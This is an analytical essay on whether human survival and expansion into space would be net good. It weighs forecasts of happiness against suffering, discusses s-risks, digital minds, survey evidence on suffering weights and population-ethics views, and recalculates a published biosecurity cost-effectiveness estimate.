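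Unrelated aims can still lead to opposite actions. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, but they want to preserve the ecosystems in which animals suffer, so they may consistently oppose someone who wants to reduce that suffering. The reply is that such people can compromise, for instance by keeping the ecosystems and using biotechnology to improve the animals' lives, whereas people with truly opposite aims have nothing to trade. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that this is less reassuring for readers whose considered values are unusual. Agents who share most people's values could still build a future that such readers think is terrible.

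### Beings without power

The weakest point of the argument, which they also concede, is that most future beings may have no say in anything. Powerful agents might create sentient beings to use, for example, as digital workers, experimental subjects or characters in entertainment. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin discuss how digital minds could vastly outnumber humans in a fairly short time, and how a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours because electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons. Good intentions won't protect these minds if the agents in charge don't care about them.

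How they would fare then depends on what their lives are like by default. For animals, the default may be bad. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can secure them. Animals also escape pain quickly and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be stronger to produce the same learning. Designed minds don't have this evolutionary history, so the default for digital workers is unknown. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if happy workers don't cost much more than miserable ones, a little concern from their makers might be enough to make their lives good.

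Factory farming is a discouraging precedent. Most people around the world say they care about the welfare of farm animals, but factory farming has grown anyway because it makes meat cheaper. If suffering turned out to be useful for learning or for getting work done, mild concern might not do much to prevent it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly rely on the fifth step to answer this. A mind built to be happy would produce far more happiness from the same energy than a mind built for work would produce happiness or suffering. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and only a tiny fraction of that goes into our most intense experiences. As an invented example, suppose digital workers use 30% of all resources and produce one unit of net suffering per unit of resources. Altruists can create happy minds that produce 100 units of happiness per unit of resources. Sadists are just as efficient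 at producing suffering but use one fortieth as many resources as the altruists, a ratio Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed when estimating how much suffering humanity might relieve in space. The altruists then need only about 0.3% of all resources to offset the suffering of the workers and the sadists' victims. If altruists and sadists produce only one unit of happiness or suffering per unit of resources, the altruists need about 31%.

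So the argument works only if somebody creates happy beings on purpose and is good at it. Many people today want everyone who exists to be happy but see no particular reason to create additional happy people. If that attitude lasts, the altruists' share could be close to zero, while the workers would exist anyway because they are useful. But if the required share is only 0.3%, a small, unusually enthusiastic minority would be enough.

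### Whether good is harder to make than bad

Another objection about efficiency is what Anthis lists as the "complexity asymmetry": suffering may be simpler than whatever makes a life good, and therefore easier to produce. This is a version of the Anna Karenina principle, by which success requires many things to go right, so a single fault is enough for failure. Someone may think a good life needs freedom, knowledge and real relationships as well as pleasure. Many people say they would refuse to plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would give them any experiences they liked, because none of it would be real. But hardly anyone thinks intense pain has to be real in this sense, or has to come with anything else, to be bad.

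Suppose a future is worth 1,000 if it meets every condition for a good one. If it misses any, it is worth −50, because it contains little of value and some suffering that no agent wants but that arises as a by-product. With three conditions, each with an independent 50% chance of being met, one future in eight meets them all and the expected value is about 81. With five such conditions, one in 32 meets them all and the expected value falls to about −17.

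The objection is weakest where it assumes that the five conditions are independent. Agents who understand what makes a life good, and care about it, will pursue all of the conditions together. If either all five hold or none do, half of all futures are good and the expected value is 475. The objection also has little force for people who think that happiness alone makes a life good, since happiness may be as simple as pain. Still, anyone who appeals to the complexity of value to explain why AI is hard to align should apply it here too, and lower their estimate of H.

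Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the rather good futures contain more net value than the rather bad ones contain net suffering, though they don't claim that most futures will be good. Their reason is that agents in the bad futures mostly spend their resources on things that are neither good nor bad for anybody. This is plausible when suffering is a by-product, but less so when somebody has a reason to cause it.

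### Routes to suffering on a vast scale

An s-risk needs a cause that can operate across all or much of a civilisation. Indifference is the most obvious candidate because it requires no malice and has caused most of the suffering people are responsible for so far. Its possible scale can make up for a low probability. A one-in-a-million chance that settlers will spread wildlife, or detailed simulations of it, to the equivalent of a million Earths adds one Earth's worth in expectation. But an equally small chance of a million planets full of happy beings counts for just as much. Indifferent agents may also have no use for workers who can suffer since, as Anthis notes, builders might leave out the capacity to suffer if it doesn't help with the task.

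Threats are more worrying in one respect, because they work best against agents who care about others. In Anthis's example, one agent threatens to torture many simulated copies of another unless it hands over some of its resources in space. The threatening agent would want the suffering to be as great as possible, and might design minds for that purpose. But a threat that works never has to be carried out, and agents can commit in advance to ignoring threats, which removes the reason to make them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that future agents will probably put few resources into blackmail, since it leaves everyone worse off overall. However, nobody believes threats that are never carried out. Anthis counts long prison sentences, which governments carry out every day, as a present-day example of using suffering as a threat.

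War between powerful groups could do similar damage to soldiers and captives who can feel. The losing side in a war usually loses more than the winner gains, so both would do better to agree on how to divide whatever they are fighting over. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect little conflict because a civilisation that has survived long enough to settle space has presumably learned to make such agreements. This is a good reason to expect little conflict before settlement, but a weaker one afterwards. Even rational opponents may fight if they can't check each other's strength or trust each other to keep a bargain, and both problems could get worse between groups many light years apart.

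The remaining motive is sadism, which is rare. Most of the suffering that people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. But the laws that restrain sadists wouldn't restrain a dictator, who might rule for a very long time if he could extend his own life. He would still have to prefer cruelty to everything else he could do with his power, but deliberate cruelty could produce a great deal of suffering with few resources. If altruists use 40 times as many resources as sadists, a unit of resources used for agony must produce 40 times as much suffering as a unit used for bliss produces happiness for the two to cancel. With k = 40, they would cancel if each unit produced equal amounts of suffering and happiness.

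Anthis also points out that people could cause suffering intentionally without being sadists, for revenge, justice, religion or sport, and he lists safaris and war games among the things settlers might enjoy. His essay shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from the record. He cites factory farming both as evidence that people do harm unintentionally, since nobody wants the animals to suffer, and as evidence that they do it intentionally, since they could stop and choose not to.

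### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Someone who can't tell from all this whether the future will be good might prefer to leave the question to later generations. If we survive, our descendants can decide not to expand into space if that looks bad, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Survival therefore has option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Bostrom similarly argued in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that humanity would always have the option of letting itself go extinct later.

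Avoiding extinction gives our descendants the option to change course if the future looks bad. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that this option is valuable only if they would be both able and willing to use it well. But descendants who are wise, powerful, well coordinated and concerned for everyone's welfare would probably be making the future good already. The bad futures are mostly ones in which our descendants are powerful but unwise or divided, and those descendants wouldn't use the option. The thesis adds that the option could also do harm, since a small group might end humanity when its prospects were excellent.

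Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same point with some invented numbers. The analyst is unsure whether to adopt a moral view that gives priority to suffering or one that also values happiness, and whether indifferent or good agents will control the future. The four combinations are equally likely, and the value of settling space in each is:

| Moral view | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
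| Priority to suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness counts as well | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. Good agents who came to accept the first view would decide not to settle space, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option not to settle is therefore worth 2.5, but the −100 remains because indifferent agents would settle space anyway.

They also modelled these considerations more generally. With a 90% interval for the value of the future from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option value was 0.07. That is about a third of the 0.22 or so that the option would be worth if the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero and descendants never made a mistake, replacing every bad future with one worth nothing. An option value of 0.07 could decide a valuation that was otherwise exactly balanced, but an average future value of −0.1 would probably outweigh it.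 An analyst also has to check that the forecast of H and S doesn't already assume that wise descendants will avoid the worst mistakes, because adding the option value would then count the same benefit twice.

Anthis goes further and calls the argument circular. The main reason to doubt the value of survival is that humanity may use its options badly, so assuming that it will use them well doesn't answer the doubt. He also thinks the option may not last, since a civilisation that has sent out self-copying probes can't easily call them back. He allows two exceptions. People who expect the danger of extinction very soon may think that they and their colleagues will still have some control if humanity survives it. Someone who blames most future suffering on evolution or aliens, rather than people, can trust our descendants without circular reasoning.

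### Scoring the arguments

One way to weigh the considerations on each side is to score them and add up the scores. In his 2022 essay, Anthis lists 23 arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good. Six favour a positive answer, including historical progress and cooperation, and six favour a negative one, including threats and our record of harming animals. The other eleven could go either way. He scores each argument by how strongly he thinks it supports a positive or negative expected value, and combines the scores in several ways. Across different methods, applied to his own scores or other people's, about 30% of the totals are highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. Hardly any are highly positive.

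These percentages describe how often various ways of adding up personal judgements lead to each result, so they don't imply a 70% probability that the future is bad. They would change if he tried other methods, even if he learned nothing new about the future. He tells readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

The method used to combine the scores can change whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose one argument scores +3 and two others score −2 each. Simple addition gives −1. If each point stands for a factor of ten, the scores become 1,000, −100 and −100, and the total is +800. The same fact may also support several arguments and so be counted more than once. Anthis tries to divide shared evidence among the arguments it supports, but this takes further judgement. His list also includes what would happen in the universe without us, so an analyst who estimates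 U separately shouldn't use his total as a score for the human future alone.

More basically, the weights measure strength of evidence, not amounts of value. An argument about a very unlikely future may deserve a low score as evidence about what will happen, but that future can still dominate the expected value, as an s-risk with a 1% probability did in the first section. A total of −5 therefore can't replace H − kS in the formula.

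The scores can help people find out where they disagree. Two people who fill in the same list can see whether they differ over, for example, threats or the nature of digital minds, and then argue about that. A long list also makes it harder to overlook arguments. Anthis complains that earlier work, including that of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, concentrates on three considerations and so covers only a small part of the evidence. If reasonable scores and methods seldom produce a highly positive total, that is some evidence against treating a very good future as the obvious default, though weaker evidence than several independent studies would provide, since one person drew up the list.

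### What experts expect for digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experiences. They asked what the net welfare of all digital minds would be ten years after the first one was created, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the 52 answers had a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4. A fifth of the 52 answers were negative.

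Their reasons resemble the arguments above. On the positive side, developers might design digital minds to be happy, and happy ones might work and sell better. Training could also link success at a task with pleasant experiences. On the negative side, users might not realise that the systems can feel, the law might not protect them, and the training itself might hurt. Respondents disagreed widely about what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally. The median was 37%, but few people gave answers near it, and many gave answers close to none or close to all. That share matters for the argument from aims, because a developer who doesn't know that a system can feel won't design it to be happy.

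The result is mildly encouraging about intentions, but it is little evidence of whether the future as a whole will be good or bad. It covers only the first decade of digital minds and leaves out humans and animals. Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore systems with much less capacity for welfare than a human, whereas Anthis worries most about small, strange minds that nobody thinks to protect. Caviola and Saad warn, too, that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

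Surveys of AI researchers have asked how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity in the long run. Their results can't fill the gap, because a respondent may answer "bad" due to the risk of extinction, whatever they think life would be like if humanity survived. To be useful for H and S, a survey would have to ask people to assume survival, tell them which beings to count, and ask how large the good and bad outcomes might be as well as how likely they are. The median forecast among Caviola and Saad's respondents was that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of a billion humans. The respondents also expected the public to underestimate that capacity considerably.

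## Choosing how much suffering weighs against happiness

Two analysts who agree on every forecast of happiness and suffering can still disagree about whether human survival is good if they weigh suffering differently. Often an analyst only needs to know whether the suffering weight k is above or below the value at which the result changes sign.

### The break-even weight

The bracket L + H − kS − U equals zero when k has the value

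k* = (L + H − U) / S

Below k*, survival is better than extinction, and above it survival is worse. If L and U are small enough to ignore, k* is H/S, the forecast ratio of happiness to suffering. With S set at 1, the results are:

| H/S | k* | Bracket at k = 1 | Bracket at k = 5 | Bracket at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 995 | 980 |

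A forecast of ten units of happiness to one of suffering therefore supports survival at k = 5 and opposes it at k = 20. At a thousand to one, the choice between these weights hardly matters.

Althaus makes the same comparison under other names in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. The N-ratio is the moral weight a person gives to bad things, and the E-ratio is the ratio of good to bad they expect in the future. The more a person's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the more they should favour reducing extinction risk. If their N-ratio is higher, they should prefer to prevent s-risks or improve the future in other ways.

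The replacement value U needs some care here, because it already includes weighted suffering and so changes with k. If whatever replaces us would contain happiness H′ and suffering S′, then

k* = (L + H − H′) / (S − S′)

Suppose H is 100 and S is 10, and an AI civilisation would contain 20 units of happiness and 8 of suffering. If we ignore L, k* is 80/2 = 40, four times H/S. If the AI civilisation would instead contain 12 units of suffering, more than our own future would, the bracket becomes 80 + 2k. This is positive at any weight, and a higher k strengthens the case for survival.

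### What counts as one unit

A value of k means nothing until the analyst defines the units of happiness and suffering. Halving the unit of suffering doubles S and halves the right k, so kS stays the same. An analyst who takes S from one source and k from another will get kS wrong if the sources used different units.

One method matches experiences by intensity. An hour of happiness and an hour of suffering each count as one unit if a person who went through both would call the two hours together neutral. k is then a purely moral weight. The method works fairly well for a good meal and a mild headache, but very few people have known both bliss and torture, and nobody can experience the two at once to compare them.

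Another method starts from the trades people say they would accept. If someone would accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years, the day and the ten years count as equal. But this builds the moral weight into the units, so k is 1 by construction and any disagreement becomes one about the size of S. Knutsson points out that if there are no factual units of happiness and suffering, two people who disagree about whether suffering weighs more may differ only in how severe they judge the same suffering to be. Althaus also doubts that objective units exist, and advises people to say which good and which bad they are comparing.

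A third method counts the resources needed to produce each experience. According to Knutsson (2017), Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. Energy is measurable, but a unit based on it mixes a fact about engineering with a moral judgement. Anthis notes that if suffering takes fewer joules to produce, the choice of units can make this look like a moral asymmetry. Suppose a kilowatt-hour used for agony produces ten times as much suffering as one used for bliss produces happiness. An analyst can record this as S = 10 with k = 1, or as S = 1 with k = 10. Entering 10 for both counts the difference twice and makes kS ten times too large.

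### What people say they would accept

The most thorough survey evidence comes from Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*. In their first experiment, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love while the rest always feel as if they are being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants said what percentage of the time everyone would have to spend in the happy state, and their average answer was 75%.

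This doesn't establish that k is 3, because torture may be more intense than falling in love. If it is ten times as intense, the same answers imply a k of 0.3 in units of equal intensity. Caviola and colleagues therefore told another 278 people that the two kinds of experience were mild and equally intense, and that an hour of each would leave a person neutral overall. The average fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, which gives happiness and suffering essentially equal weight.

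One more experiment makes it hard to read any k off such answers. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with mild experiences at −1 and +1. The last column below treats the scale as literally true and calculates the k that the average answer would imply:

| Happy people at | Unhappy people at | Average share of happy people required | Implied k |
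|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 162 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 0.05 |

Respondents adjusted their answers in the right direction, but by far too little. Someone who took the scale literally and weighed both sides equally would require about 1% happy people in the third row and 99% in the fourth. The first two rows are more usable because the intensities match, and they are weak evidence that people give suffering more extra weight when it is extreme.

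Questions about accepting or inflicting pain produce far higher weights. In *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* (2015), Tomasik asked respondents to imagine a genie who would add happy, youthful years to the end of their lives if they first agreed to burn in flames for one minute. Almost half said that no number of years would be enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts the share at around 45% of 99 people. Tomasik cautions that some respondents may have distrusted the genie, assumed that the burns would last, or not wanted to live longer anyway.

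Caviola and colleagues also describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute each of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. But a person can think the resulting world better and still refuse to press the button, for the same reason they would refuse to harm one patient to help five. The questions about whole worlds are therefore closer to what k measures.

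Averaging the answers to those questions understates extreme views, though. A respondent who thinks no happiness could make up for torture has to answer 100%, which represents an infinite k but barely moves the average percentage. People may also misjudge the experiences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that a person might judge differently at home in front of a computer than under torture. A k between 1 and 3 fairly describes the average view about populations in the surveys, but they also suggest that a large minority would reject any finite k, at least for the worst pain.

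### Symmetry and the Very Repugnant Conclusion

On the symmetrical view, k is 1 when the units match in intensity. The main attraction of this view is that it respects people's judgements about their own lives. If a woman says that her hour of pleasure made up for her hour of pain, an analyst who records a loss overrules her. This argument is weaker when the pain and pleasure belong to different people, because the person who suffers is not compensated.

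A well-known argument against symmetry is the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion. It builds on Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius adds tormented people to the larger population. Suppose world A has a billion people, each with a welfare of +100. World B has 100 billion people at −100 and a vast number at +0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. A's total welfare is 10^11, and the tormented people in B contribute −10^13. If B has slightly more than 10^15 people at +0.01, its total is higher than A's. The symmetrical view therefore implies that it is better to create B, with its 100 billion tormented people, than A, where everyone is very happy.

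A moderate extra weight on suffering doesn't avoid this. At k = 10, B still comes out better if it has about 10^16 barely good lives instead of 10^15. The argument therefore counts against every view with a finite k. A defender of such a view can reply that nobody can imagine 10^15 lives, so intuitions about them are unreliable. That reply is reasonable, but it also gives us less reason to trust the intuition that a vast number of happy lives would be enormously valuable.

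A milder version of this conclusion also arises in ordinary forecasts. If 10^16 people will live and one in a million has a life of torment, there will be ten billion such lives. With a k of 1 or 10, they barely change the total. This result is easier to accept because most of the other people might be very well off, unlike those in world B, but a reader might still think it matters that ten billion people are in agony.

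### A finite extra weight

The simplest departure from symmetry is to raise k, say to 3 or 20, while still accepting that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Negative utilitarianism* calls this the "weak" form of the view that suffering matters more. The arithmetic stays the same, and this view fits the surveys better than either symmetry or absolute priority. But it is hard to justify any particular number.

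A single number may also be too crude. In Althaus's example, Anna would want many years of a flourishing life in return for one minute of torture, but only an hour of it for a week of depression, so no single k describes her view. An analyst can represent it by splitting S into grades and giving each its own weight. Suppose S is 10, of which 9.9 is moderate suffering with a weight of 1 and 0.1 is extreme suffering with a weight of 1,000. The weighted total is 9.9 + 100 = 109.9, which exceeds an H of 100. Extreme suffering is only 1% of S but makes the net value negative, so an analyst using this approach should forecast it separately.

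### Absolute priority for extreme suffering

Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a version of this view, "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", from premises that many people accept. On this view, some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, but wants to find out what we would have to give up to reject it.

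The argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that adding any group of happy people to the world, together with enough people whose lives are even just barely not worth living, makes the world worse.

Mogensen then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten billion times a million. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
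2. Take any group of happy people, however large. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it.
3. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it outweighs the happy people too.

The steps also rely on three background assumptions: any two populations are comparable, "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, and the value of adding people doesn't depend on who else exists. Mogensen thinks the first is the easiest to give up, but giving it up helps very little. It might then take ten billion tortured lives, rather than one, to outweigh any amount of good, but he cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. For the expected number of tortured lives to stay below ten billion, each person's chance of such a life would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

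Anyone with a finite k avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. They then have to accept that enough lives that are barely not worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony, a claim that philosophers call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. The alternative is an infinite weight, which means accepting absolute priority, so anyone who finds one of these views unbelievable has a reason to accept the other.

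Absolute priority can seem absurd, because it implies that a future with 10^16 blissful lives and one tortured life is worse than no future at all. It also needs a threshold of pain beyond which no amount of happiness can compensate, even though ordinary happiness can make up for pain just short of it. If the view ranks actions by expected extreme suffering, a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture outweighs a guaranteed benefit to everyone alive, and it would hardly be permissible to build a road. Toby Ord calls negative utilitarianism a "non-starter" in a passage quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

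Defenders answer that views which add up pains have absurd results too. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* compares two options. In the first, everyone spends a century without pleasure or pain and then feels one minor pain. The second includes a century of torture. If the population is large enough, views that add up pains imply that the second option is better.

Some defenders also appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong of using the child, since his own reaction disappears when he imagines her in a distant country, where her misery does nothing for the city. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”* replies that her misery, though horrific,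 is mild compared with the worst suffering possible, so a defender can set the threshold far above it. This is fair, but a higher threshold makes the view relevant to fewer lives.

Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with the view is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since somebody will almost certainly have a life below the threshold. The *Comments* dispute this in two ways. First, the view compares tortured lives only with happy ones, so a supporter might still consider an extinction caused by AI, which would kill 8 billion people, as bad as many tortured lives. Second, survival might reduce extreme suffering, for instance if humanity learned to end it in other species or prevented a worse civilisation from taking our place. In the extended break-even formula, an infinite k makes every term except S − S′ irrelevant. The only remaining question is whether there would be more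 extreme suffering with us or without us, so forecasts of what follows an AI takeover matter more on this view than on any other.

Mogensen also considers rejecting the second premise. On a view called lexical total utilitarianism, each life has one score for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and another for minor pleasures and pains. The second score counts only when the first is tied. Very good lives can then outweigh any number of slightly bad ones, but barely good lives can't outweigh torture, so the view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It could also change the result for animals, because the short lives of most wild animals, if they are bad, may be only slightly bad. In that case, even the ten thousand trillion ants alive today couldn't outweigh the best human lives. But anyone who uses the view has to decide which experiences are deep enough to count, and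 a pig's terror on a factory farm may not be minor.

### When creating happy lives adds nothing

The procreation asymmetry concerns who comes into existence, not how bad pain is. It holds that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". One justification is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. A person who never exists misses nothing, so creating them doesn't make them better off, whereas a person with a terrible life may be worse off for having been born. Critics doubt that existence can be worse for someone than non-existence if it can never be better.

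On this view H drops out, along with any happy lives in U, and if nothing would replace us the bracket is L − kS. S is also smaller than before, because it now counts only lives that are bad on balance and leaves out pain within lives that are good overall. Even so, a tiny share of bad lives is enough to outweigh L. The 8 billion people now alive have about half their lives left on average, which makes L about 4 billion full lives. If 10^16 people will live after them, and k is 1, survival is bad if more than one in 2.5 million of those people has a life as bad as an ordinary life is good. Caviola and colleagues cite the philosophers Beckstead and Holtug for the claim that the asymmetry favours extinction, and Frick and Nebel, who dispute it.

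Survey respondents seem not to share the view, which philosophers often treat as common sense, that creating happy people is neutral. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of respondents thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision to have it. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the Caviola paper in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, is only weakly confident that people reject this asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

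### Dividing credence among the views

Few people are certain of any of these views, so a natural response is to give each a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability) and average their results. Suppose H is 100 and S is 10, with L and U ignored, and an analyst has 90% credence that k is 1 and 10% credence that it is 100. The average k is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 100) = 10.9. The bracket is then 100 − (10.9 × 10) = −9, so survival looks bad because of a view the analyst considers unlikely.

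That result depends on an unstated assumption that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views and that they disagree about suffering. They might equally well agree about suffering and disagree about happiness, which is then worth 1 on the first view and 0.01 on the second. The average value of a unit of happiness is 0.901, and the bracket is 90.1 − 10 = 80.1. The credence in the higher k needed to reverse the sign is about 9% if the value of happiness is held fixed, but about 91% if the value of suffering is. Neither view determines which value should be held fixed.

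Some competing views agree on enough to be put on a common scale. For example, supporters and opponents of the procreation asymmetry can agree about how bad a miserable life is and disagree only about the value of happy ones. With 40% credence in the asymmetry and 60% in symmetry, happy lives count for 60% of their usual value. If all the suffering falls in bad lives, the bracket is then 60 − 10 = 50.

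Very large weights make the problem worse. If happiness is the fixed unit, a credence of one in 100,000 that k is a million adds 10 to the average k, which is enough to turn the example negative. Any credence above zero that k is infinite makes the average infinite. Anthis says that for someone who accepts absolute priority for suffering, this argument alone arguably outweighs all the others on his list. With simple averaging, it outweighs them even for someone who gives absolute priority one chance in a trillion of being right. But if suffering is the fixed unit, an infinite k only makes happiness worthless, and a 1% credence in it lowers the bracket from 90 to 89.

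An analyst might also give a small credence to the opposite view, that some good, such as the best human lives, can outweigh any amount of suffering. The average then has one term of minus infinity and another of plus infinity, so it is undefined however carefully the analyst estimates the credences.

One option is to rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake. A view with 1% credence then gets 1% of the weight in the average, whatever its k. But a view on which survival hardly matters then has as much influence per point of credence as one on which everything depends on it. Another option is to average only the views with a finite k and report absolute priority separately, with its own forecast of extreme suffering with and without us. This keeps an improbable view from deciding the whole valuation unnoticed, and readers who hold that view can still find their answer. For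 the finite views, an analyst should give k* and the credence that would reverse the sign on each scale, because a reader who sees only the average can't tell how much of it comes from the choice of unit.

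## Putting a single probability on a good or bad future

An analyst who has chosen a suffering weight may still be unable to forecast H and S separately. A simpler approach is to suppose that everything after the present generation will be worth either +M or −M, and to state the probability q that it will be the good one. The expected value is

q × M − (1 − q) × M = (2q − 1) × M

Lowering q from 100% to 75% halves the estimate, and lowering it to 60% leaves a fifth of it. These reductions are small when M is astronomical. If M is 10^16 life-years, a q of 51% still leaves 2 × 10^14, about 500 times the remaining life-years of everyone now alive. The estimate falls to zero only when q reaches 50%. Below that it is negative, and it keeps falling at the same rate as q falls.

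The bracket also includes L, which is 4 × 10^11 life-years if the 8 billion people now alive have 50 years left each. If nothing of value replaces us, the bracket is L + (2q − 1)M, which is zero when q is 49.998%. Including the present generation therefore changes the sign only if q is just under 50%.

### The case for knowing nothing

*Axiological Cluelessness* argues that such a q may be the right one. It defines "strong axiological cluelessness" as complete ignorance about the net value of the future thousands of years or more from now. On the weak version, we know something, but so little that our decisions should account for the doubt.

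Most of the evidence comes from past forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years, found that their accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. Some demographers advise against forecasting population more than 30 years ahead. The error scores of "superforecasters", a group chosen for their accuracy, are roughly twice as high a year before an event as just before it. If that trend continues, the preprint argues, their accuracy will fall to chance less than a century out. The preprint also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict the course of history because it depends heavily on future knowledge, which nobody can predict without already having it.

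All this is good evidence that nobody can describe the far future in detail, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict whether it will be good. Someone who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still predict that she will beat a beginner. The argument from what future agents will want similarly predicts an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But it assumes that powerful agents will be trying to make the future good, which is part of what pessimists doubt.

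### Recalculating a biosecurity estimate

To see how ignorance changes a published figure, the preprint recalculates the cost per life-year that Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculated in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* for a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk. Their paper estimates the risk in three ways, each with a low and a high figure, which gives six results.

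Under complete ignorance about whether the far future will be good or bad, it contributes nothing to the estimate, and the life-years at stake fall from 10^16 to 4 × 10^11. The preprint compares the resulting costs per life-year with $100, its figure for the best global health charities according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. The programme is less cost-effective than the charities on five of the six estimates. With a 50.1% probability of a good future, it is more cost-effective on four, and the preprint concludes that the case for reducing existential risk is "quite robust" to doubt about whether the future will be good or bad.

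The published arithmetic contains an error. At even odds the cost should be

$250 billion / (N × 4 × 10^11 × 0.01) = $62.50 / N

where N is the risk over a century. At the highest risk, 2%, that is $3,125, but the preprint has $31.57. Its figures fit a programme that removes 99% of the risk instead of 1%, which makes the costs 99 times too low. (It also copies one risk as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, so that row is too low by a further factor of ten.) At 50.1%, the two-outcome model puts 0.002 × 10^16 + 4 × 10^11 = 2.04 × 10^13 life-years at stake, and the cost is about $1.23 / N. The corrected figures below use these two formulas, and the last column gives the q at which the programme would match the charities.

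| Risk over a century | Good future certain | Even odds, published | Even odds, corrected | 50.1%, published | 50.1%, corrected | q needed for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $31.57 | $3,125 | $0.40 | $61 | 50.06% |
| 0.05% | $5 | $126 | $125,000 | $1.60 | $2,450 | 52.5% |
| 0.014% | $18 | $4,509 | $446,000 | $57 | $8,750 | 58.9% |
| 0.008% | $31 | $7,891 | $781,000 | $99.83 | $15,300 | 65.6% |
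| 0.005% | $50 | $12,626 | $1.25 million | $160 | $24,500 | 75% |
| 0.00016% | $1,563 | $394,571 | $39 million | $4,991 | $766,000 | None |

So at even odds the programme does worse than the charities on all six estimates, and at 50.1% it does better on only one. Doing better on four requires a q of about 66%. The preprint's main idea still holds after the correction, since 66% is only modestly optimistic, but that is much higher than 50.1%.

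The required q depends on how cheaply the programme reduces risk. A hypothetical AI safety programme costs $10 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At a q of 50%, it costs $250 per life-year, counting only people now alive. Raising q to 50.003% lowers the cost to $100 per life-year.

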